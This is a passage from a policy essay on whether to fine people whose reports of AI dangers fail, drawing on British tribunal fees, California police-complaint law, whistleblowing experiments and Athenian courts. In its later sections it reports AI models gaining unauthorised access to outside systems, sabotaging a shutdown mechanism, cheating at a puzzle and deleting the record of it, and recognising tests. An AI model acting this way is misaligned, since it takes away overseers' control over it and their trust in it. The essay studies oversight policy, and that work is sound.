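No authority appears to have fined people for failed AI reports, so nobody can count the honest reports such a fine would deter. The nearest evidence comes from British employment tribunals, complaints against the police in California, and laboratory games about whistleblowing. In each case, honest people risked a loss by coming forward, though the risk was not quite the same as an Athenian prosecutor's.

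### Fees in British employment tribunals

Until July 2013 a British worker could take an employer to a tribunal for free. The government then introduced fees of £390 for a simple claim, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for a complex one, such as unfair dismissal. Ministers mainly wanted tribunal users to pay part of the cost, but they also hoped to discourage weak and vexatious claims.

The fee worked rather like an outcome-based penalty, because a tribunal would normally order the employer to refund a worker who won. So workers with strong claims had less to fear than workers with weak ones. If the fee had deterred mostly weak claims, the share of claims that succeeded should have risen.

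The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), which ended employment tribunal fees, records that the number of claims fell by 66% to 70% after the fees were introduced and stayed down. According to a government review, the improving economy could explain a fall of only about 8%. The proportion of claims that succeeded was also consistently lower than before, and the government accepted that it had no basis for concluding that only the stronger cases were going ahead.

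Officials had badly underestimated how much the fees would reduce claims. In their more pessimistic forecast, claims fell by 5% for every £100 of fee, or by about a fifth for simple claims. Simple claims actually fell by more than complex ones, although they cost a third as much to bring.

The fee seems to have screened out small claims rather than weak ones. In the year before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000. By 2015–16 only 8% did.

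Suppose an employer owes a worker £500 in wages, and the worker has an 80% chance of winning a claim that costs £390 in fees. A government study shortly before the fees were introduced found that only about half of successful claimants were paid in full, even after taking steps to enforce the award. If the other half received nothing, this worker would have a 40% chance of collecting £890, the wages plus the refunded fee. That is worth £356 on average, less than the £390 fee, so a sensible person would give up despite having a good case.

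Small wage claims may also be easier to prove than discrimination, so losing them could have pulled the success rate down. (Another possibility is that more of the strong claims settled before anybody filed them.)

Acas, the public conciliation service, surveyed people who had failed to settle a dispute but hadn't gone to a tribunal. Fees were the most common reason they gave, and more than two-thirds of those who gave it said they couldn't afford to pay. The government estimated that there were about 8,000 such people in a single year, but suggested that they might only have been unwilling to cut other spending. The judges saw no obvious reason to disbelieve these people.

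The UK Supreme Court held that the fees were unlawful because they created a real risk of keeping people from justice. It did not require proof that the fees had shut out a particular worker. The judges accepted that discouraging frivolous cases is a legitimate aim, but found that the government had not shown it needed fees this high to achieve it. They also said that people have a right to bring arguable claims that turn out to fail, and that ministers had ignored the public benefit of workers enforcing the law.

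That last criticism applies more strongly to AI. A worker who wins back unpaid wages keeps them, but an engineer who warns California about a dangerous model gets nothing, and all the benefit goes to the public. The closest parallel in the tribunals is a claim that seeks no money, such as one about rest breaks. Senior tribunal judges said these claims fell in number more than most.

The fall of two-thirds doesn't predict what would happen to AI reporting, because workers had to pay in advance, however strong their claims, while a fine for failure is charged later and only if the report fails. But the tribunals do show that a charge can favour strong cases in theory and still deter a great many of them.

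### A warning to people who complained about the police

In 1995 California's legislature passed a much narrower measure, which made it a crime to file a misconduct complaint against a police officer while knowing it to be false. Before accepting a complaint, the police had to have the complainant sign a warning, in bold capitals, that a knowingly false complaint could lead to prosecution.

Supporters of the bill told legislators that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department alone had received more than 500 complaints in a year, of which 60% to 70% were unfounded. The law as written punished only lies, so honest complainants faced no penalty even if their complaints were unfounded.

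Judges disagreed for more than twenty years about whether that was true in practice. The state's highest court upheld the law in 2002. A federal judge rejected that ruling in 2004 and described the law as a "potent disincentive" to complain. A federal appeals court also found it unconstitutional the next year, because it punished people who lied against an officer but not people who lied to protect one. Los Angeles stopped using the warning under an agreement with the federal government and didn't bring it back when the agreement expired in 2013.

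The city's police union sued in 2017 to restore the warning, arguing that the form was necessary to prevent false complaints that would tie up an officer's career, LAist reported. The union won in the lower courts, which felt bound by the 2002 decision. But on 10 November 2025 the state's highest court reversed itself by six votes to one (Ettinger 2025, *6-1 Supreme Court strikes down statute that could inhibit complaints*).

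The majority opinion in the California Supreme Court's *Los Angeles Police Protective League v. City of Los Angeles* identifies five features of the law that, taken together, deter truthful or at least well-meant complaints:

- It singled out complaints against one group of officials, whose work is of particular concern to the public.
- It punished lies by complainants but not lies by witnesses who backed the officer in the investigation that followed.
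- The police could not accept a complaint until its author had signed a warning about prosecution.
- It described the forbidden statements vaguely and inconsistently.
- A false statement didn't have to be material to the alleged misconduct, or to harm the officer.

The judges did not decide whether any one of these alone would be enough. They agreed that the legislature could act against abusive complaints, but held that this law burdened more honest speech than it needed to. The California Department of Justice's *Changes in the Law Regarding California Penal Code Section 148.6* (2026) confirms that both the crime and the warning are gone. The union asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, but the docket for *Los Angeles Police Protective League v. City of Los Angeles* (2026) shows that the justices declined on 26 May 2026.

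An honest person can fear a law against lying because the authorities can't see what a complainant knew and may not believe them. The ACLU of Southern California (2023), a civil-liberties group, named three kinds of complaint in a brief that the law discouraged: true ones with little evidence behind them, ones about conduct that might or might not be legal, and ones that mix accurate statements with mistakes. The engineer with the odd logs could be in all three positions at once, because they have only a few lines of a log, aren't sure that the event meets the legal definition of an incident, and may have got the sequence wrong.

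Justice Goodwin Liu dissented, writing that nobody had shown the law to pose a substantial risk to protected speech. He thought it no worse than laws against perjury or false police reports. He has a point about the evidence, since a court can find that a law deters people without measuring how many. Comparing complaints in Los Angeles before and after the city dropped the warning would test for deterrence more directly.

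Under the ruling, California can still use its general laws to punish people who lie to an AI office. A special offence for false reports about AI developers would be riskier, even though developers are private companies and the judges gave weight to the public's interest in complaints about officials. Such an offence would be easier to defend if it covered only important statements and applied equally to developers' lies. The ruling also suggests that even a safeguard as light as a sworn statement could deter some honest reports, depending on how the form describes the risk of prosecution.

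### Whistleblowers in the laboratory

We can't tell from the tribunals or the police complaints how many honest people stayed silent, because nobody knows how many had something true to report. Researchers do know that number in a laboratory experiment. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) had 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, play 30 rounds of a game about misconduct at work.

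In each round, an employer chose whether to break a rule. Breaking it made the employer money and harmed a bystander. An employee then decided whether to report the employer to a prosecutor, who could pay for an investigation that always uncovered the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who earned nothing for that round if dismissed. In some versions of the game, the employer could not dismiss anyone who had reported.

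Some employees were more productive than anyone the employer could hire to replace them. They were almost certain to keep their jobs if they said nothing, so reporting was the only real threat to their jobs. The economists also ran versions in which the available replacements were unproductive, which gave employers less reason to dismiss the less productive employees.

| Employee | Dismissal rate after silence, without protection | Dismissal rate after a report, without protection | Share who reported real misconduct without protection | Share who reported it with protection |
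|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 1% | 30% | 64% | 89% |
| Productive, poor replacements | 1% | 29% | 52% | 92% |
| Less productive, poor replacements | 18% | 77% | 48% | 95% |

This is the most direct evidence that a penalty silences truthful people. When productive employees faced a roughly 30% risk of dismissal, truthful reporting was 25 percentage points lower in one version and 40 points lower in the other. The last row is harder to interpret because protection also saved some employees who would have lost their jobs anyway. But the stakes were tiny. A dismissal cost about €2.70, and only if that round was one of the three that counted towards the player's earnings. The bystander's loss was also small, so the students had less reason to speak up than someone who fears a disaster.

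Protecting everyone who reported, however, led employees who expected to lose their jobs to report innocent employers. The economists therefore tried stricter rules, which protected an employee only if the prosecutor investigated the report, or only if the investigation also found misconduct. In the next table, the first figure in each pair is for less productive employees and the second is for productive ones.

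| Who received protection | Reported real misconduct | Reported an innocent employer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76%, 64% | 23%, 14% |
| Anyone who reported | 97%, 89% | 81%, 38% |
| Anyone whose report led to an investigation | 90%, 81% | 72%, 27% |
| Only those whose report proved correct | 92%, 80% | 19%, 5% |

The last row is the best experimental support for judging reports by their outcome. When employees were protected only if their reports proved correct, baseless reports fell sharply while truthful ones held steady. But employees in this game knew for certain whether the employer had broken the rule, and the investigation never made a mistake. An honest employee's only risk was that the prosecutor might not investigate. The economists don't recommend the strict rule, partly because proving misconduct in court can take years and the whistleblower has no protection in the meantime.

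None of the treatments in these games fined an employee whose report failed, which is the case that matters most here. The employee lost protection from dismissal instead. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention other experiments in which rewards made people report more, one of which compared rewards with fines for *not* reporting.

Even when honest reporters speak up, prosecutors can ignore them. Prosecutors investigated 93% of reports when nobody had protection, but only 65% when everyone who reported did. As a result, 38% of actual misconduct went undetected with protection, compared with 29% without it. Defenders of penalties could fairly cite this as a reason to limit baseless reports.

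But a stricter rule did not fully restore the prosecutors' trust. When protection required a correct report, 76% of reports were accurate, up from 54% when it required only an investigation, yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both cases. They may have kept doubting reporters even after most of the reason for doubt was gone.

### What AI insiders already risk

Direct evidence about why AI employees stay silent is scarce. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked instead at well-known whistleblowers from 15 other industries, including energy and intelligence, between 1978 and 2020. At least 57% of them suffered retaliation, at least 43% suffered damage to their careers, and four received death threats. Fear of retaliation had been a reason not to report in more than 40% of the cases.

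AI employees have further reasons for caution. Much of their pay may be in shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows how an employer can use vested equity as leverage. Even without a threat, shares create a conflict of interest, because an engineer whose warning delays a major product may reduce the value of their own shares.

An engineer whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country if dismissed. Beri and Baker propose that officials grant such people S visas, an American category for informants and witnesses who help the authorities.

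Broad confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. The current and former employees who signed the open letter of June 2024 complained that these agreements kept them from taking their concerns outside the companies. Whistleblower laws can override such agreements, but usually only for a disclosure that meets the legal test. An employee who wrongly believes a disclosure meets that test could lose their job and be sued for breach of contract.

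A fine would add to all this, probably when the reporter could least afford it. Suppose an engineer has $150,000 in accessible savings and spends $8,000 a month. If the company dismisses the engineer after a failed report, the savings will last nearly 19 months, or about six if the authority also imposes a $100,000 fine. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours.

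The company can also have its lawyers check a report before filing it, and if it files often, an occasional fine becomes a predictable expense. The engineer will probably make only one such report in a lifetime, and so can't spread the risk of a fine over many reports.

A penalty can also discourage the people whose support an honest reporter needs. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper about Britain's health service, models this with a whistleblower and several colleagues. If the report fails, the whistleblower is punished and any colleague who supported it loses reputation. A colleague who withheld support may end up better off.

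Suppose an AI authority fined everyone who signed a failed report. An engineer's colleagues would then have a reason to keep quiet about what they had seen in the logs. Without their evidence, a true report would be more likely to fail, so the engineer would be less willing to file it.

### Would honest people report anyway?

People who favour a penalty can answer that many whistleblowers don't calculate the odds. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of their cases, and most of those people spoke up despite having a lot to lose. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists the seriousness of the danger among the factors that influence whether people report. A $1,000 fine may not deter someone who believes that a model could kill thousands of people.

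This evidence has a serious gap because the 30 cases include only people who reported successfully, and leave out anyone the risks silenced. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who kept quiet. In addition, at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, whereas a penalty for failure mainly threatens people who are less sure, such as an engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that something has gone badly wrong.

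*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the same study, offers some evidence on how uncertainty affects truthful reporting. In one laboratory treatment, investigations missed 30% of real misconduct. Protection still required proof, so an employee could now report real misconduct and lose the job anyway. Truthful reporting fell from 92% to 86% among less productive employees and from 80% to 76% among productive ones, but neither fall was statistically significant.

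The employees in this treatment risked very little by reporting. The less productive ones could expect to lose their jobs if they stayed silent, so they had almost nothing to lose. The productive ones lost their jobs for a true report only if the prosecutor investigated (which happened after 73% of reports), the investigation missed the misconduct, and the employer then retaliated. If employers retaliated 30% of the time, as in the game without protection, only about one true report in 15 ended in dismissal. The result suggests that a small risk deters few honest people, which looks encouraging for a penalty they would rarely suffer, but it doesn't show what a large fine would do.

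The British tribunals' record before the fees is better evidence for a high threshold. Tribunals could already make people pay the other side's costs, but generally only if they had behaved vexatiously, abusively, disruptively or otherwise unreasonably. Under that rule, workers brought about three times as many claims as they did after the fees took effect. The rule may have deterred some honest workers, and nobody knows how many, but workers still brought many claims. A penalty for reports that an authority judges hopeless or abusive would be more like that rule than like the fees.

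The fees suggest that even a small penalty can do harm. In 2017, £390 was a little over a week's pay at the minimum wage, but it made many claims pointless because the sums at stake were also small. The state AI channels offer no reward, so even a modest fine could deter people from reporting. An engineer who expects a catastrophe might report it anyway, but one who has seen a minor failure of a safety control, which harmed nobody and might be a logging error, has much less reason to risk a fine. Reports of such near misses would probably disappear first, although an authority needs them to help prevent later accidents.

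A high threshold also reassures only the people who know about it and trust it. An authority might fine one honest reporter in a thousand, but an engineer reading the form would see only that it fines reporters and would have to guess how often. The authority could publish the number of fines each year and an anonymised account of what each person had done, but it would have no record to publish in its first year, when it most needs to win insiders' trust.

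## Whether a failed report shows bad faith

A fine for failed reports is fair only if failure is good evidence that the reporter acted in bad faith. In Athens it arguably was, because both sides had spoken for the same length of time and more than four-fifths of a jury of hundreds had rejected the charge. A prosecutor who lost that badly had probably brought a very weak case, and people could fairly suspect that he knew it. An AI authority that closes a report will seldom have such good grounds for suspicion.

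### What 501 votes could measure

Suppose each of 501 jurors independently votes to convict with probability 0.25. The prosecutor gets about 125 votes on average, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than about 20. His chance of getting 100 votes or fewer, and so owing the fine, is about 0.5%. If the probability is 0.15 instead, he gets about 75 votes on average, and his chance of owing the fine is about 99.9%. A drop of only 0.10 in each juror's probability of convicting therefore takes him from almost certainly avoiding the fine to almost certainly owing it.

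A small panel can't do this. With five reviewers, less than a fifth of the votes means no votes at all.

| People voting | Votes that fall short of a fifth | Chance of falling short if each vote has probability 0.25 | Chance if each vote has probability 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 24% | 44% |
| 25 | 4 or fewer | 21% | 68% |
| 101 | 20 or fewer | 14% | 93% |
| 501 | 100 or fewer | 0.5% | 99.9% |

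The weaker case is about 200 times as likely as the stronger one to fall short with 501 jurors, but less than twice as likely with five reviewers. The small panel would also penalise some respectable cases. If each reviewer had a 40% chance of finding a report convincing, all five would reject it about 8% of the time, which would practically never happen with 501.

These figures make the Athenian jury look more reliable than it was, because the jurors all heard the same two speeches and so their votes were not independent. Suppose a case persuades 25% of jurors on average, but only 15% if the defendant speaks well and 35% if he speaks badly. If he is equally likely to do either, the prosecutor falls short of a fifth of the votes about half the time, instead of once in 200 trials. The votes of 501 jurors measured very precisely how the speeches had gone that day, but adding more jurors would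 not have made the vote a better measure of the case itself.

The votes also measured popularity. Lyttkens and colleagues quote the historian Headlam, who observed in 1891 that the courts were the only outlet in Athens for the political passions that the English expressed at elections.

Even a jury that judged the case perfectly would not have shown what the prosecutor believed. A wide defeat is better evidence of bad faith than a narrow one, but only if honest people seldom misjudge their cases by that much. Bebchuk and Chang accept that a court needs "some sense of how these errors are distributed" before it can set the margin. A court that has heard thousands of car-crash claims may have that sense, but an AI authority in its first year has no past reports from which to learn how wrong a sincere engineer can be.

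### The prosecutor and the reporter compared

An AI reporter's position differs from an Athenian prosecutor's in almost every respect that made the vote informative:

| | Prosecutor in an Athenian public suit | Person who reports an AI danger |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Brings the case and argues it | Supplies information, and officials decide what to do with it |
| Hearing | A trial at which both sides speak | Usually none |
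| Failure | A jury acquits, and officials count the votes | Often just inaction by the authority |
| Evidence | The prosecutor can gather it before going to trial | The accused company holds most of it |
| Subject | Usually something the defendant has already done | Often something that may happen in the future |
| Identity | Known to everyone in court | Possibly unknown even to the authority |

The Athenian prosecutor chose the charge, decided when to go to trial and could often drop the case beforehand. If the case failed at trial, he was largely responsible. An engineer who reports odd logs has no such control. The official who takes over may ask the company the wrong questions, or accept a poor explanation because it sounds technical.

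The engineer resembles an Athenian witness more than an Athenian prosecutor. Athens did not fine a witness merely for supporting the losing side. To have him punished, someone had to sue him for lying, as Callimachus considered doing. Even a prosecutor's supporting speakers, such as Anytus and Lycon, seem to have risked nothing under the one-fifth rule.

Inaction by an authority is much weaker evidence of bad faith than an acquittal. Officials in California, New York and Illinois may leave a public report unread, or close it because it duplicates another or describes something outside the statutory definition. California said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold, so an accurate public report of it could still have "failed". If the office in the earlier example received 1,000 reports a month, investigated 30 and treated the rest as failures, it would fine 970 people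 a month without investigating their claims.

The authority could fine only people whose reports it had investigated and rejected. That would be fairer, but the investigators would still depend on the company for most of the evidence.

### When the accused holds the evidence

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The company found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July.

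The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling files for outside evaluators, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

If an engineer had reported the January incident to a regulator on 1 August, Anthropic could honestly have replied that it had searched 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, and that this was not one of them. Five independent reviewers might well have rejected the report unanimously. But the report would have been true, and a fine would have punished the only person who had noticed an incident that the company's search missed.

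Outside experts can also change their minds when they see more of the evidence. On 14 August Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low. In February it had called the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reviewers from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, then read the company's internal version of the August report.

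Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' still limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards and training. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

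Suppose an outsider had complained in August that Anthropic's monitoring was weak. A panel with only the public version might have dismissed the complaint, while a panel with the internal version would have found some support for it. The outsider would have been equally honest either way, so the difference between the two verdicts can't be evidence of bad faith.

Even METR's reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing.

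METR had much wider access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version of the August report said the research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a factor above two was plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

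METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An employee who reported in August that the models had crossed it would have looked wrong to anyone with only the public report, but possibly right to METR.

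Better access doesn't always produce a clear answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence the evaluators saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. If specialists who have the documents can't agree on what they mean, a reporter who picked one plausible reading and turned out to be wrong has not shown bad faith.

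Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A British House of Commons committee asked about the basis for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December 2026, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, replied that the company could not give the committee the missing material because it might help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

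The company may have a good reason to keep evidence confidential, but an authority can't treat a report as baseless if the authority hasn't seen the evidence that might support it. A state regulator would need legal power to demand that evidence and would have to protect it afterwards.

### A warning that no panel could yet score

On 8 September 2026, AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026). The resignation message also accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

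Coxon posted the warning publicly and did not need an authority to accept it. If a similar warning reached a regulator that fined people for failed reports, what would a panel vote on?

It could check some of what Coxon said. One claim was about what people at the companies believe, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Another was that models know when someone is testing them, which Coxon called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Researchers can test that, and *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that frontier models often can tell.

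The panel could not check whether AI is likely to kill everyone by the end of the decade, and waiting wouldn't help much. If the disaster happened, nobody would be left to confirm the warning. If it didn't, a person who had put the chance at 10% would have thought the safe outcome 90% likely, and a person who had put it at 1% would have thought it 99% likely. The safe outcome would favour the 1% estimate only slightly, and it would be absurd to fine the first person on that evidence.

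A panel also can't run a test today that would settle the question. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra adds that companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

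Reviewers who had to vote anyway would rely on what they already thought about AI risk. Five researchers who share Hubinger's worries might all support Coxon, while five who think such fears are science fiction might all vote against Coxon. Such a vote would resemble an Athenian jury's vote on a politician's popularity, though with far fewer jurors.

Athenian juries sometimes judged questions about the future, such as whether a decree was unwise. The jurors were partly deciding what the city wanted, which citizens can settle by voting, and many of them knew a good deal about public business. Lyttkens and colleagues report that about a third of citizens would have had practical experience of running the democracy. But a vote can't settle whether a future AI model will escape its developer's control, and nobody has experience of a model that could kill everyone.

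Coxon's behaviour is better evidence of good faith than any future outcome could be. According to Axios, Coxon gave up equity to leave the company, and people don't usually abandon valuable shares to spread a story they think is false. The warning could still be wrong, since sincere people can badly misjudge risk. The OECD's entry on the episode, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), appears in a collection of AI incidents and hazards, but its summary is AI-generated and the entry is not a finding that the danger is real.

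### Which reports a panel could score

A defender of the Athenian approach can accept all this and still argue that some AI reports are much easier to judge than Coxon's. Athens did not apply the one-fifth rule to every accusation. A legislature could exempt warnings about future risk and reports by insiders, and keep a penalty for reports whose failure suggests bad faith. The best candidates for a penalty are reports of a dated incident with logs, claims for a reward and complaints by a rival company.

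If someone reports that a particular model broke into a particular server on 12 January, investigators can look for the transcript and ask the server's owner what happened. If the report comes with a log, they can also check whether the log is genuine. A forged log is strong evidence of bad faith, without any need for a vote count like the one Athens used.

A genuine log can still be hard to confirm, because AI models don't always behave the same way twice. Turtayev and colleagues mention an experiment in which o3, an older OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs. If 7% is the true rate, an authority that rejected reports after one failed rerun would reject 93% of accurate reports of this kind. With ten runs, it would still miss the behaviour 48% of the time, and it would need 42 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

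Claims for a reward are easier to score because the organiser can tell people in advance what evidence to supply. In August and September 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, offered prizes for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Each entrant sent in a prompt, a description and a self-contained software environment so that anyone could repeat the test. The organisers ran an agent on every entry and used a language model to look for misbehaviour in the logs. People then examined every entry and chose the winners.

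In the entry that won the $1,000 top prize, the agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between stacks, without writing a program. It wrote one anyway. When the game detected the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded it. The deletion command is in the log, so nobody has to take the entrant's word for what happened.

But only nine of the 295 entries won anything, and losing does not show that the other 286 were made in bad faith. The judges wanted examples that were new and had "viral potential". An accurate account of a model cheating at chess could have lost because the behaviour was already well known. A reward programme that also fined people for hopeless claims would have to decide whether a claim was true separately from whether it deserved a prize.

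Entrants could also revise their prompts until the agent misbehaved, as Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge. That was acceptable in a competition, but a rival could do the same to produce a misleading complaint, for example by running a competitor's model 1,000 times and reporting the single dangerous answer as typical. The log would be genuine, so an authority should also ask how many attempts the filer made and require the filer to keep records of the failed ones.

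A panel could score rival companies more fairly than any other reporters. They choose whether to file, have the resources to check first, and have no job at the accused company to lose. More importantly, the panel can examine the evidence a rival held when it filed.

Suppose a start-up reports that a competitor has lost control of an unreleased model. The competitor may refuse to show its logs, and the panel may never find out what happened. But the panel can ask the start-up how it knew. If the start-up produces a message from a worried contractor, it had some reason for concern, even if the contractor was mistaken. If it has nothing, the panel can conclude, without seeing any of the competitor's documents, that the report was baseless.

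### What the panel would need

The panel should therefore vote on whether the filer's own evidence gave any reasonable basis for the report. This is easier to judge than whether the incident happened, and even five reviewers could do it fairly reliably if honest and empty reports looked different enough. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of seeing a reasonable basis in an honest but mistaken report, and a 5% chance of seeing one in an empty report. All five would reject the honest report only about 1% of the time, and the empty one about 77% of the time.

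A clever rival could narrow that gap by preparing a file that looked reasonable. The panel would then have to establish that the file was dishonest, so the penalty would become one for proven dishonesty.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers vote independently, so they should record their votes before discussing the report. Athenian jurors also voted without conferring. The authority could choose reviewers for each case by lot from a larger group of specialists, so that companies wouldn't know in advance whom to influence. Lyttkens and colleagues note that one of the main purposes of the Athenian lotteries was to prevent bribery. No company involved in a case should have the right to veto or edit the panel's decision, as Anthropic did with METR's October review.

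Using software to enlarge the panel wouldn't solve the problem. An office could have a language model judge the same report 501 times at little cost, but every copy would have the same training and so would tend to make the same mistakes. Their votes would be even less independent than those of Athenians who had heard the same speeches.

Reviewers also need the option of giving no verdict. If the filer's case depends on a log that the developer has deleted or refuses to produce, the missing log shouldn't count against the filer. Disagreement among the reviewers about what the evidence means shouldn't count against the filer either.

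The authority would have to record what the filer in each case knew at the time, what evidence the panel asked for, what it received and how each reviewer voted. If new evidence appeared, as it did at Anthropic in August, the authority could then reopen the case and refund any fine. After several years it could also use the records to work out how often unanimously rejected reports turned out to be true, but until then it would be guessing where to set the margin.

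A rival that filed anonymously could still lose by five votes to none and owe nothing.
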